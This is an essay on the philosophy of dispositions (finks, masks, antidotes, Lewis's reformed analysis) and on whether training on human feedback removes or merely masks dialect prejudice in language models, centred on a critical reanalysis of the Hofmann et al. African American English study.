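# Has training removed a disposition from a neural network, or only masked it?

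## Dispositions, masks and finks, and how a language model produces text

A disposition is a property of responding in a certain way in certain circumstances. The standard example is fragility. A fragile glass would break if struck, and it is fragile even while it sits untouched in a cupboard. Philosophers call the circumstances (here, a blow) the stimulus, the response (the breaking) the manifestation, and the thing that has the disposition (the glass) its bearer. Solubility and irascibility are also dispositions, and philosophers have given dispositional accounts of belief, colour and value.

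An object can have a disposition without ever showing it. A glass that survives a blow may be tough, or it may be fragile but protected by something. The same ambiguity arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots. Suppose a developer trains a model until it stops producing contemptuous remarks about people who speak a particular dialect. The training may have removed the prejudice, or the model may still have it while something blocks its expression. Deciding between these explanations requires some philosophy of dispositions, where the distinction comes from, and a basic understanding of what training does to a model.

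### The simple conditional analysis

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers took the claim that a thing has a disposition to mean no more than a certain "if" sentence. The simple conditional analysis puts the idea in a formula:

*x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C.*

C stands for the stimulus and M for the manifestation. On this analysis, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the philosophers who explicitly endorsed the analysis.

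The word "would" matters because "if it undergoes stress, it breaks", read as a plain logical conditional, is true of anything that never undergoes stress. An iron pot that nobody ever strains would then count as no less fragile than a porcelain vase, as Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023) point out in *Dispositions and Powers*. A counterfactual conditional, which concerns what would happen under stress, can be false of a pot that is never strained.

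The formula implies that a thing has the disposition if and only if the conditional is true of it. Philosophers have found counterexamples to both the "if" and the "only if".

### Finks

In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis credits C. B. Martin with the decisive counterexamples to the simple analysis. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a machine, the electro-fink, that instantly makes the wire live when a conductor touches it. The wire would therefore conduct if a conductor touched it, so on the simple analysis it is already live. But it is actually dead before the touch, because it gains the disposition only when the conductor touches it.

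The machine also has a reverse cycle. When connected to a live wire, it makes the wire dead the moment a conductor touches it. The wire loses the disposition at the touch, so no current flows. The conditional is therefore false of the wire even while it is live. A fink is any factor that adds or removes the disposition itself when the stimulus occurs.

An electro-fink on its reverse cycle doesn't need magic to work. It can be an ordinary fast circuit-breaker, provided the manifestation in question is a current strong and long enough to electrocute somebody, rather than any flicker of current. The wire stays live for the moment the breaker takes to react, but Lewis points out that manifestations often take time too. When a glass is struck, tiny cracks accumulate before it breaks, and if the glass loses the disposition partway through, the process stops. Similarly, the breaker can cut the current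 before it has flowed long enough to electrocute anyone.

A defender of the simple analysis can also deny that the protected object keeps its disposition, because a thing that would lose its fragility when struck may not be properly fragile. Lewis replies with the case of a sorcerer who likes one glass from a production line. The sorcerer has done nothing to the glass, but he watches it, resolved to cast a toughening spell the instant anything strikes it. His glass is a perfect duplicate of the others, which are fragile, so it must be fragile too.

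The argument depends on the premise that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, whatever surrounds them. Lewis supports this premise with the case of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who has a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie comes to harm, but the disposition responsible belongs to the brother. Not every philosopher accepts the premise.

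### Masks and antidotes

A mask prevents a disposition from manifesting, but the disposition remains throughout. Mark Johnston, in *How To Speak of The Colors* (1992), gives the example of a fragile glass cup with packing inside it. A glass cup shatters in stages: a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many bonds break. When the packed cup is struck, the packing supports it from within and prevents the deformation, so the cup does not shatter. The glass is still as fragile as it was without the packing.

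Alexander Bird calls the same kind of factor an antidote. In *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004), he considers a person who swallows a fatal poison but has also taken something that changes the body's physiology so that the poison does no harm. The poison itself is unchanged and still disposed to kill, but it doesn't kill. According to Bird, a disposition needs both the properties of the object that produce the effect (its causal base) and suitable surrounding conditions in order to show itself. Finks remove the causal base, whereas antidotes interfere with the conditions. An antidote can also be in place long before the stimulus arrives, which a fink, as Bird describes it, cannot.

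Telling a fink from a mask in a real case may require knowing the mechanism. Bird gives the example of an irascible man who believes that anger is a sin. When provoked, he might swallow a fast-acting drug that makes him placid. The drug changes the neurophysiology behind his temper, so his irascibility is finkish. Or he might bite his tongue, which leaves him irascible and only stops him from showing it. A bystander would see much the same thing either way, a man who was provoked and did not shout.

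A mask need not block a disposition's manifestation completely. According to Gus Turyn, in *On dispositional masks* (2021), a factor masks a disposition if it makes the manifestation less likely or makes it occur to a lower degree. On this view, thin padding that protects a glass in most falls is a mask even in a fall that breaks the glass. This notion is more useful than complete blocking for things that behave probabilistically, as language models do.

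### Mimics

Sometimes the manifestation occurs without the disposition. Lewis gives the example of the Hater of Styrofoam, which he credits more or less to Daniel Nolan. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and if the Hater is within earshot, he comes and tears the dish apart. The dish would then end up broken if struck, so it counts as fragile under the simple analysis. That seems wrong, because the Hater causes the breakage and the dish lacks whatever makes glass fragile.

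Johnston has a starker version, in which an angel finds a gold chalice garish to the point of sacrilege and has decided to shatter it if somebody drops it. He then imagines that the angel has the same plan for a cup that really is fragile, and would smash it in a way that has nothing to do with its fragility. The cup has the disposition and breaks when dropped, but its breaking does not manifest the disposition. Anyone designing a test should remember that observing a response does not show what produced it.

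### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis did not conclude from finks that conditionals are useless for understanding dispositions. He moved the conditional down a level, from the object to its causal base. Leaving out some refinements, his reformed analysis is this:

*x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has some intrinsic property B of which the following is true: were C to occur, and were x to keep B for long enough, C and B together would cause x to M.*

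The clause about keeping B deals with finks. If the sorcerer's glass were struck and kept its microstructure, it would break. The sorcerer would in fact change the microstructure, but the analysis concerns what would happen if it stayed the same, so it correctly counts the glass as fragile. It also correctly implies that the dead wire is not disposed to produce a current when touched. Before the touch, the wire has no property that would join with the touch to produce a current, and the one the electro-fink supplies later doesn't count.

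Lewis's full version requires B to be the complete cause of the response, so far as the object's own properties go, and not just *a* cause. Otherwise a glass with half of the properties needed for fragility, and a fink that would supply the other half, would count as fragile now. Lewis also noticed that an object can swap one causal base for another. A glass might be fragile because of property B1, lose B1 when something strikes it, and gain a different property B2 that makes it break anyway. The glass is fragile before the blow and it breaks, but the breaking does not manifest the fragility it had before, and someone who watched only the outside of the glass could not tell.

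A mask leaves the causal base of a disposition in place. When Johnston's packed cup is struck, it keeps its molecular structure throughout, but it does not break. The clause that rescued the sorcerer's glass does not help here, because the cup has not lost any property. Taken at face value, the reformed analysis implies that the packed cup is not disposed to break when struck.

Lewis knew of this objection and thought it a matter of careful wording. He held that a poison should be defined as a substance disposed to kill if ingested without its antidote, not just if ingested. Likewise, the packed cup is disposed to break when struck without packing. On his view, a philosopher who speaks of masking and one who writes the exception into the stimulus may differ only in how they describe the same facts.

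The reply has two weaknesses. The first, noted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it is in tension with Lewis's own premise that duplicates have the same dispositions. If the packed cup is disposed to break only when struck without packing, and not when struck, then it differs in disposition from an unpacked duplicate, which surely is disposed to break when struck. Lewis refused to accept that duplicates could differ in this way when he discussed the sorcerer's glass.

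Bird's objection is more practical. Suppose we replace "disposed to kill" with "disposed to kill in the absence of any antidote to any poison". A man takes dimercaprol, which counteracts arsenic but not cobra venom, and then a cobra bites him and he dies of the venom. The venom's plain disposition to kill explains his death, but the longer one can't, because he had an antidote to some poison in his blood and so the stimulus it requires never occurred. We can't list all the antidotes instead, because nobody knows them all.

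This dispute matters less for judging claims about training than it might seem, though. Both sides agree that the packed cup would break if somebody removed the packing and struck it, and that a toughened cup would not, so we can look for that difference without settling the dispute.

### "Fragile" and "disposed to break when struck"

Part of the trouble with all these examples is that "fragile" does not come with its stimulus and manifestation written on it. Philosophers therefore separate conventional dispositions, which everyday words such as "fragile", "soluble" and "poisonous" express, from canonical dispositions, which a phrase of the form "disposed to M when C" spells out in full. (Friend and Kimpton-Nye note the alternative labels "covert" and "overt", which have nothing to do with covert and overt bias.)

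To expand an everyday word into the full phrase, we have to decide what the word covers. Shattering is surely a manifestation of fragility, but it is less clear whether splintering or the collapse of a house of cards is one. Striking is a stimulus, and perhaps twisting and shaking are too. "Poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, though a speaker may leave that to context. Some words also require the response to come about in a particular way. Lewis suggests that "fragile" does, which is why we hesitate to call the styrofoam dish fragile, though he says he has no idea whether doing so would be false or just misleading. "Lethal virus" has no such requirement, since we call HIV lethal even though it kills indirectly, by disabling the body's defences against other infections.

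Lewis therefore first translated the everyday word into one or more canonical dispositions, then asked what it takes to have those. Without the translation, people can argue at cross purposes because each has a different stimulus in mind. The shortcut of saying that a fragile thing would break if struck "under standard conditions" or "other things being equal" is risky. If "other things being equal" comes to mean "unless it doesn't break", the claim is true of everything. Some philosophers avoid the phrase by asking in what proportion of the relevant cases the object would respond.

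"Prejudiced" is a conventional word too, and a much looser one than "fragile".

### How a language model turns a context into text

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text as input and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's context is everything it receives at a given step: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's latest question, and any part of the answer it has already produced.

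Each token enters the model as a list of numbers. A series of layers combines and transforms these lists, so that the numbers at one position come to depend on the tokens before it. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that govern these operations. Training sets their values, which are then the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results. They exist only while the model processes a particular context, and they differ from one context to the next.

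At the end of the series each token *v* in the vocabulary has a score, *z_v*, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

*p(v | context) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)*

The sum in the denominator runs over every token *u* in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. If the vocabulary had only three words and the context were "The train was", scores of 2 for "late", 1 for "full" and 0 for "empty" would give probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the computation for the next word.

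If training lowers the score of "late" from 2 to −3, its probability drops to about 1 per cent. It cannot reach zero, because exp of any finite number is positive. This makes a model unlike a glass, which either breaks or does not. When people say that training has stopped a model from producing something, they mean that training has made that output improbable in the contexts that somebody tried.

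Training sets the model's weights, usually in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and, at each position, assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is −log *p*, which is small when that probability is high and large when it is low. An algorithm calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the penalty, makes a small change, and repeats this many times. The resulting model continues text much as its sources would have, and prejudices that shaped the sources can also shape the continuations.

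Fine-tuning continues the same nudging on a much smaller collection, chosen by the developer, for instance questions paired with good answers. Training on human feedback works from comparisons. People look at two answers to the same question and say which they prefer, and the developer trains a separate model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. The developer then adjusts the weights of the language model so that answers with a high predicted reward become more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying from the model as it was before this stage, so that the quantity they try to maximise is roughly

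*average reward − β × (divergence from the earlier model)*

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms concern outputs. The reward depends on the text of the answer, and the divergence measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved. Neither of them specifies what should happen inside the model to bring the new probabilities about, and many different settings of the weights could produce the same answers to the questions used in training.

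### A packed glass or a toughened one

Some ways of stopping a model's behaviour are clearly like packing. A developer can put an instruction in the context ("do not comment on the way people speak"), or run a filter that deletes offending answers before the user sees them. Neither changes the weights, and anyone who removes the instruction or the filter can see what the model does without it. The weights usually stay fixed while the model runs, so nothing in a conversation can act on them as an electro-fink acts on a wire.

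Fine-tuning and training on human feedback are harder to classify because they change the weights themselves. This doesn't prove that they change the disposition, since a small adjustment to the weights could leave in place the mechanism that produced the old behaviour and add another that suppresses its output. Philosophers dispute whether this would count as a mask, given that the packing in Johnston's example is not part of the cup. The adjustment could instead take the old mechanism apart. Lewis mentions that glass-blowers anneal a newly made joint to make it less fragile. Annealing changes the glass itself, rather than adding something like packing that could later be removed.

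Training that stops a behaviour may be like packing a glass, which leaves it fragile, or like toughening it, which makes it less fragile. The two outcomes can look alike from the outside. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a preprint on Aristotle's idea of character and the evaluation of language models, makes the general point that a model's outputs under a sample of conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. Other evidence could still help to tell the outcomes apart. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that many philosophical disputes about these systems depend at least partly on empirical findings about their internal mechanisms and what they acquire in training, and this seems to be a good candidate for such a dispute.

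## The dialect study and its claim that training masks prejudice

A prominent claim that training masks prejudice comes from research on African American English (AAE), a dialect linked with Black Americans whose ancestors were enslaved. In a March 2024 preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues wrote that human feedback "teaches the language models to mask their racist attitudes on the surface" and leaves subtler racism unaffected. The revised version, published in *Nature* that August as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, replaces "mask" with "obscures" in the corresponding sentence but uses the phrase "masked stereotypes" elsewhere. Dan Jurafsky, one of the four authors, said in a Stanford HAI news article, *Covert Racism in AI* (2024), that even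 the most sophisticated methods of aligning models with human preferences "just mask the problem".

The study compares overt stereotypes, which a model shows when the prompt names a racial group, with covert stereotypes, which it shows when only the dialect signals the speaker's race. The authors claim that human feedback improved the overt stereotypes but did not change the covert ones.

### Matched guise probing

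Sociolinguists use the matched guise technique to study people's attitudes to languages and dialects. In the classic version, a bilingual speaker reads the same text in French and in English, and listeners describe what they think the speaker is like. Since the speaker and content are the same, any difference in the descriptions reflects attitudes to the language. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique to language models and called it matched guise probing.

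They started with 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with a translation into Standardized American English (SAE). One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into an unfinished sentence, such as *A person who says "…" tends to be*, which does not mention race. They then recorded the probability that the model gave to each of 37 adjectives, including "lazy" and "intelligent", as the next word. For each adjective *x* they calculated an association score:

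*q(x) = average over all pairs of log [ P(x | sentence with the AAE text) / P(x | sentence with the SAE text) ]*

If "lazy" has a probability of 2 per cent after the AAE text and 1 per cent after the SAE text, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average, and a positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE.

Small changes in a prompt can shift a model's probabilities unpredictably, so the researchers used nine sentence frames. They also repeated the test with 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not translations of one another. This is more realistic, because people who speak different dialects tend to write about different things, but some of the difference may then come from the topic rather than the dialect. To measure overt stereotypes, they replaced the tweets with a named race, as in *A person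 who is black tends to be*, and compared "black" with "white".

The score *q* compares an adjective's probability in two contexts, so it does not depend on how probable the adjective is in general. If training made "lazy" ten times less probable after every text, *q* would not change. Matched guise probing can therefore detect an association with "lazy" in a model that would hardly ever print the word.

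Two summary measures matter for the claim about training. *Strength* is the average score of the adjectives that Americans applied to African Americans in a 1933 study, minus the average score of the other adjectives. *Favourability* is the average of how favourably people rate the five highest-scoring adjectives, from −2 to 2, with more weight given to adjectives with higher scores.

The researchers tested twelve models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on human feedback.

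### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

The five adjectives most associated with AAE were the same for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5: "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". For GPT-4 they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead, GPT-4's top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

Hofmann and colleagues report that the covert stereotypes were more negative than any recorded experimentally in people, and closest to those recorded in 1933. I would put less weight on this than on the other results, because the model's stereotypes and the human ones aren't directly comparable.

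The people in those studies chose traits for a named group, but the models were given only text in a dialect. A similarly covert test might have revealed worse attitudes in people too.

The models associated AAE less with jobs that need a degree, such as professor and economist, than with jobs such as cook and guard. Across the models together, jobs more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige. For GPT-3.5 alone, there was almost no such relation (R² = 0.020, p = .3), and the researchers could not run this analysis on GPT-4 because OpenAI did not expose enough of its probabilities. The prestige result therefore depends on models trained without human feedback.

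To test verdicts, the researchers described a defendant, quoted one of the tweets as the defendant's statement, and checked which verdict the model made more probable, after correcting for how probable each verdict word was without the tweet. The models favoured conviction for 68.7 per cent of AAE texts and 62.1 per cent of SAE texts. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they favoured death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of AAE texts and 22.8 per cent of SAE texts. The gap in convictions was wider for GPT-3.5 (52.5 against 34.5 per cent) and GPT-4 (49.8 against 35.3 per cent), so training with human feedback didn't stop these two models from treating the dialects differently. But the study gives no verdicts for GPT-3, so we can't tell from these results whether that training widened or narrowed the gap.

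Hofmann and colleagues also checked whether the models were reacting to any dialect, or to any departure from standard English. Appalachian English evoked the 1933 stereotypes about half as strongly as AAE did, and Indian English did not clearly evoke them at all. Randomly garbled SAE also evoked them about half as strongly as real AAE (0.048 against 0.097), although it was much harder for the models to predict. Hofmann and colleagues note that some random errors coincide with features of AAE. These results support the view that the prejudice is against AAE in particular, but the checks covered only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. A related experiment did include GPT-3.5. In it, sentences with at least three features of AAE evoked stronger stereotypes than sentences with one (0.174 against 0.072).

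### GPT-3 against GPT-3.5

The evidence about training comes from comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model that OpenAI trained without human feedback and that is not one of the twelve. Hofmann and colleagues reported the means and p values below, and the intervals are calculated from their standard deviations.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Change | 95% interval for the change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
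| Overt favourability | −0.221 | 1.047 | +1.268 | +0.85 to +1.68 | < .001 |
| Covert favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 | +0.117 | −0.34 to +0.58 | .6 |
| Overt strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | −0.254 | −0.46 to −0.05 | < .05 |
| Covert strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | +0.034 | −0.03 to +0.10 | .3 |

The *Nature* version prints the first figure as 0.221, without the minus sign. This must be a misprint, because the reported test statistic, *t*(16) = −6.4, fits −0.221, while 0.221 would give about −4.2.

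The 16 in *t*(16) is the number of degrees of freedom, which for two groups is the total number of observations minus two. Two groups of nine would give 16, and a figure caption in the *Nature* version confirms that there were nine prompts per model, so each observation is the result for one sentence frame. For the covert measures, that result is an average over thousands of tweets, whereas the overt prompts contain only a named race.

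The covert favourability scores had standard deviations of 0.580 for GPT-3 and 0.196 for GPT-3.5. If the researchers computed these by dividing by eight, as is usual for a sample of nine, the interval for the change is −0.32 to +0.55. All four printed *t* values fit better if they divided by nine, and correcting for that gives the slightly wider interval in the table.

A p value of .6 therefore doesn't mean that covert favourability stayed the same. The data are compatible with anything from a moderate deterioration to an improvement almost half the size of the overt one, but not with an equally large improvement. The overt change was larger than the covert change by 1.15, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.7 if the two are treated as independent. Even at the top of its own interval, covert favourability would be clearly negative, at about −0.57.

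The results on the strength of covert prejudice are similar. They are consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about three-fifths, so they don't support the claim in the paper's discussion that models trained with human feedback show *stronger* covert prejudice.

These intervals reflect only how much the results vary with the wording of the prompt. The study tested one GPT-3 and one GPT-3.5, so the intervals don't cover how much the results would vary if OpenAI repeated the training. Both models also received the same nine prompts, so a paired analysis would have been more suitable, but it would need more data than the published averages.

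The content of the covert stereotypes changed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3's top five adjectives were "dirty", "ignorant", "stupid", "loud" and "lazy", and GPT-3.5's were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious". Three of the five were different, but their average favourability hardly changed. Some of the difference may be noise, because GPT-3.5's adjective scores on the translated tweets correlated at only 0.19 with its scores on the untranslated ones, compared with 0.70 or more for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

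### Other differences between the two models

The history of these models suggests that they differ in more than human feedback, although Hofmann and colleagues write that comparing them let the team examine the effects of that feedback "in isolation". *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Hofmann and colleagues studied, back to code-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained on natural language and billions of lines of computer code. OpenAI then fine-tuned that model on human-written demonstrations and highly rated outputs before applying reinforcement learning from human comparisons. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, the GPT-3.5 series learned from text and code from before the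 last quarter of 2021. Ye and colleagues note that the documentation does not specify how the training of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series differed.

Different pretraining data could account for some of the reduction in overt prejudice. It could also have increased covert prejudice while human feedback reduced it, leaving little net change. Comparing code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 would have removed much of this uncertainty.

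The study also contains evidence that a gap between overt and covert stereotypes can arise without human feedback teaching a model to hide something. RoBERTa and T5 never received human feedback, yet their overt stereotypes were more positive, and their covert ones more negative, than any recorded in people.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran a cleaner test by training the models themselves. They applied matched guise probing to Llama 3 8B before and after three kinds of preference training, and repeated part of the work on Mistral. Training barely changed the pattern of covert associations and had more effect on the overt ones. This supports the dialect study's central contrast between overt and covert associations, but not its picture of favourable overt associations masking hostile covert ones. Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very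 favourable traits with AAE, and the overt associations with African Americans were unfavourable in all the models.

GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 are now old, so claims about current models need later evidence. Examples include *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) and *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which extends the method to housing decisions.

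### Judgement or prediction

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a high probability after *A person who says "…" tends to be*. The high probability may reflect something like the model's own judgement of the speaker. It may also be a prediction of how such a sentence would continue in text like its training data, which a sociologist could make accurately without sharing the prejudice.

GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, so prediction is the more natural reading for it. Ye and colleagues found that on most of the datasets they tried, GPT-3 largely stopped giving usable answers when they removed the word "Answer" from the end of the prompt. GPT-3.5 was also trained to follow instructions, so it may respond to the same unfinished sentence as a request for an opinion, while GPT-3 may respond to it as a passage to continue. Part of any difference between their scores could then come from how they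 respond to the sentence and not from a change in prejudice.

If an employer's screening software ranks applicants by these probabilities, speakers of AAE lose out whether the probabilities reflect a judgement or a prediction. The distinction matters more for the claim that a model maintains racist *attitudes* on a deeper level, and none of the study's prompts distinguishes between the two.

### "Mask" and "a fundamentally different kind of bias"

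Hofmann and colleagues say that training masks prejudice, but they also describe covert stereotypes as "a fundamentally different kind of bias" from overt ones. These two descriptions are in tension.

Masking a disposition leaves it in place, so the claim that human feedback masked GPT-3's overt prejudice needs evidence that the same prejudice persists in GPT-3.5. The covert results could be that evidence if both kinds of stereotype come from a single disposition, such as a hostility to Black people that either a racial label or a dialect can trigger. But if covert prejudice is a fundamentally different bias, we can infer little from its survival about what happened to the overt one. Similarly, if a child vaccinated against measles catches mumps, that doesn't show that the vaccine only masked a susceptibility to measles.

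The covert prejudice shows up whenever the prompt contains the dialect, so it is not masked in these experiments. Training may have masked the overt prejudice, but the study has no condition in which GPT-3.5's overt prejudice returns.

The authors' explanation of the gap also fits poorly with concealment. They suggest that developers know about overt racism and train against it, whereas common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and SAE equally. On that account, training changed the response to named groups but never addressed the response to dialect, so it could have removed the overt prejudice completely.

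A general reluctance to use insulting words is unlikely to fully explain the change in GPT-3.5's overt scores. Those scores compare responses to "black" with responses to "white", so a reluctance that applied equally in every context would have left them almost the same. They changed a great deal, so the models must differ specifically in how they respond to named races. That difference could be a block that operates when a prompt mentions Black people, or a real change in the associations. The masking claim requires a block, and the dialect evidence for one depends on whether a response to "black" and a response to AAE can manifest the same disposition.

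## Stating the disposition: what has it, what sets it off, what counts as showing it

Nobody can test the claim that a trained model "is still prejudiced underneath" until we specify what has the prejudice, what sets it off and what counts as showing it. Different answers produce different claims, and some can be true while others are false. We therefore need to say what has the disposition, and to replace "prejudiced" with a canonical disposition of the form "disposed to M when C", where M is the manifestation and C is the conditions that set it off.

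### What has the disposition

The weights are the obvious candidate for what has the disposition, since training changes them and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Harding and Sharadin make this choice in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, where they identify a language model with the function that its weights and architecture define. They treat everything around that function as a background condition, including the method of drawing a word from the probabilities, the developer's instructions and any filters.

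Harding and Sharadin think the model's boundary is largely a matter of convention, and they suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. By this rule, researchers who put the same instruction at the top of every prompt have tested the weights together with that instruction. If they vary the instruction and get the same result, they have better grounds for attributing that result to the weights.

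For claims about a product, the natural bearer of the disposition is the weights plus the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. When a screening tool ranks job applicants, the weights and the prompt produce the ranking together, and the prompt can have a large effect. *EigenBench* (2025), which compares the values that models display, combined five models with five standing instructions (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The instruction explained 79 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the model explained the other 21 per cent. These figures depend on which instructions the researchers chose, since five nearly identical instructions would have explained almost none of the variance.

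A conversation in progress can also have a disposition. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results that later steps draw on. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate that when Llama 3 70B has 100 earlier tokens to draw on, its next prediction uses 64,000 separate channels of stored information. Some of this information works like a plan. When researchers had Claude complete a rhyming couplet, they found activity representing the final word, "rabbit", before Claude had started the line. A conversation therefore has an internal state that makes some continuations more likely than others, and this state changes as the conversation goes on.

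Beckmann and Butlin ask which of these entities, if any, has a mind, and they favour candidates tied to a conversation or a persona over the model itself. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also prefers something tied to a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model partly because it doesn't change during a conversation and its behaviour varies too much between conversations. Neither reason counts against attributing a disposition to the weights. A glass has dispositions without having a mind, and weights that stay the same between training runs make it easier to find out what training did.

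Dispositions of the weights can be related to dispositions of a conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that weights may store stable character profiles that become actual characters only in a suitable conversation. If so, the weights are disposed to produce, given the right text, a conversation with its own dispositions. Similarly, unmagnetized iron is disposed to become magnetic. If a certain prompt turns a model into a bigoted character, that is evidence about the weights, but it doesn't show that they are disposed to treat applicants unfairly without the prompt.

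Finally, the bearer could be a component of the network, such as a group of units or a direction in its activations (a pattern of numbers that can be more or less present). This would suit the claim that training left an old mechanism intact and added another to suppress it. But a component may not function the same way in every context. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. With the model's usual persona, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but with an "evil" persona it was strongly active for phishing. A disposition may also be spread across many parts of a network, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* points out that no single feature may then capture it.

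### How the bearer decides between fink and mask

If dispositions are intrinsic, a fink has to change the thing that has the disposition. A prompt does not change the weights, so it cannot be a fink for a disposition of the weights, but it can mask the disposition or mimic its manifestation.

A prompt can be a fink for a disposition of a conversation. Suppose a user gets a model to play a bigoted character, and the conversation is now disposed to produce insults if anyone mentions Black people. When someone does, the developer's software detects the mention and, before the model answers, inserts an instruction to drop the character. The instruction changes the state of the conversation, so no insult appears. This works like Martin's electro-fink on its reverse cycle. The same instruction is a mask for the weights' disposition, because the weights are still as disposed as before to produce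 insults in a conversation like the original one.

Some products switch between models mid-conversation. Suppose a product hands over to a more careful model whenever race comes up. If the whole exchange is the bearer of the disposition, the switch is a fink. If the bearer is the first model's weights, the switch is neither a fink nor a mask, because those weights never receive the stimulus.

Whether a system has a disposition can also depend on whether an output filter counts as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that stops every harmful answer before the user sees it. They say that the model and filter together lack the ability to produce harmful answers, but that the model alone keeps this ability and the filter masks it. When two people disagree about whether a product "can" produce hate speech, one may mean the model alone and the other the model with its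 filter.

Training changes the weights, and Harding and Sharadin count the network before and after fine-tuning as two models. Strictly, then, no single model had the prejudice and kept it. On this view, the masking claim is that the later model has the same disposition as the earlier one, with much the same causal base, but something blocks it. We could also speak of one model that changes, as we speak of one glass before and after annealing. But comparing two models helps us remember that we need evidence about the earlier one too.

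### What sets it off

A named group is the easiest stimulus to control, because a researcher can replace "Black" with "white" and leave the rest of the prompt alone. But developers can also easily train against it, so a model's response to a named group may be a poor guide to how it responds to people in that group.

Prompts written in dialect are closer to ordinary use, since most people write to a chatbot without stating their race. But a dialect can also suggest a region, a social class or an informal setting, so a model that responds to dialect may not be responding to race. The dialect study's comparisons with other dialects and with garbled text only partly solve this problem.

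The stimulus could also be any cue to race, including surnames, neighbourhoods and schools. This comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "prejudiced against Black people", since we would still call an employer prejudiced if they reacted to names on application forms and not to faces. But no experiment can cover every cue, and a model that responds fairly to one may lack the prejudice or may not have connected the cue with race. Anyone who makes this broad claim should check separately whether the model can infer race from the cue.

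Whichever stimulus we choose, we have to say which exceptions we will allow. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, uses Gilbert Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. We expect him to warn other skaters. If he says nothing because the sun's glare stops him seeing them, or because he would enjoy watching them fall in, his silence doesn't count against the belief. But we must limit such excuses, or we could defend any claim about anyone's dispositions. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless.

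The same applies to someone who says that a model is prejudiced and then explains away every fair answer, perhaps by saying that the prompt was too formal or looked too much like a test. Some of these explanations may be right, but they should go into the description of the stimulus before the experiment, so that some possible result would count against the claim.

### What counts as showing it

Researchers can look for a manifestation in the probabilities a model assigns to negative adjectives, as the dialect study did. This measure is sensitive, but it is less clear how much these probabilities matter for what the model does in use.

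A harsher decision, such as a lower ranking for a job, matters more directly because it is what harms people. But decisions have many causes. A model may give low marks to essays in a dialect only because it often misunderstands that dialect. This is unfair and a developer should fix it, but it could be mistaken for the effect of hostile stereotypes that the model doesn't have.

With either kind of manifestation, the claim should be about a difference in degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman criticised earlier conditional analyses because we say that one thing is *more* disposed to break than another, and "it would break if struck" does not come in degrees. Most claims about training are comparative, so they should specify a quantity, such as the gap between a model's responses to two dialects, and how large a gap would matter.

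Endorsing a stereotype is also different from reporting that other people hold it. A model that completes "Speakers of this dialect are" with "lazy" appears to endorse the stereotype, but if it gives the same word when asked what Americans said in a 1933 survey, it may just be answering correctly.

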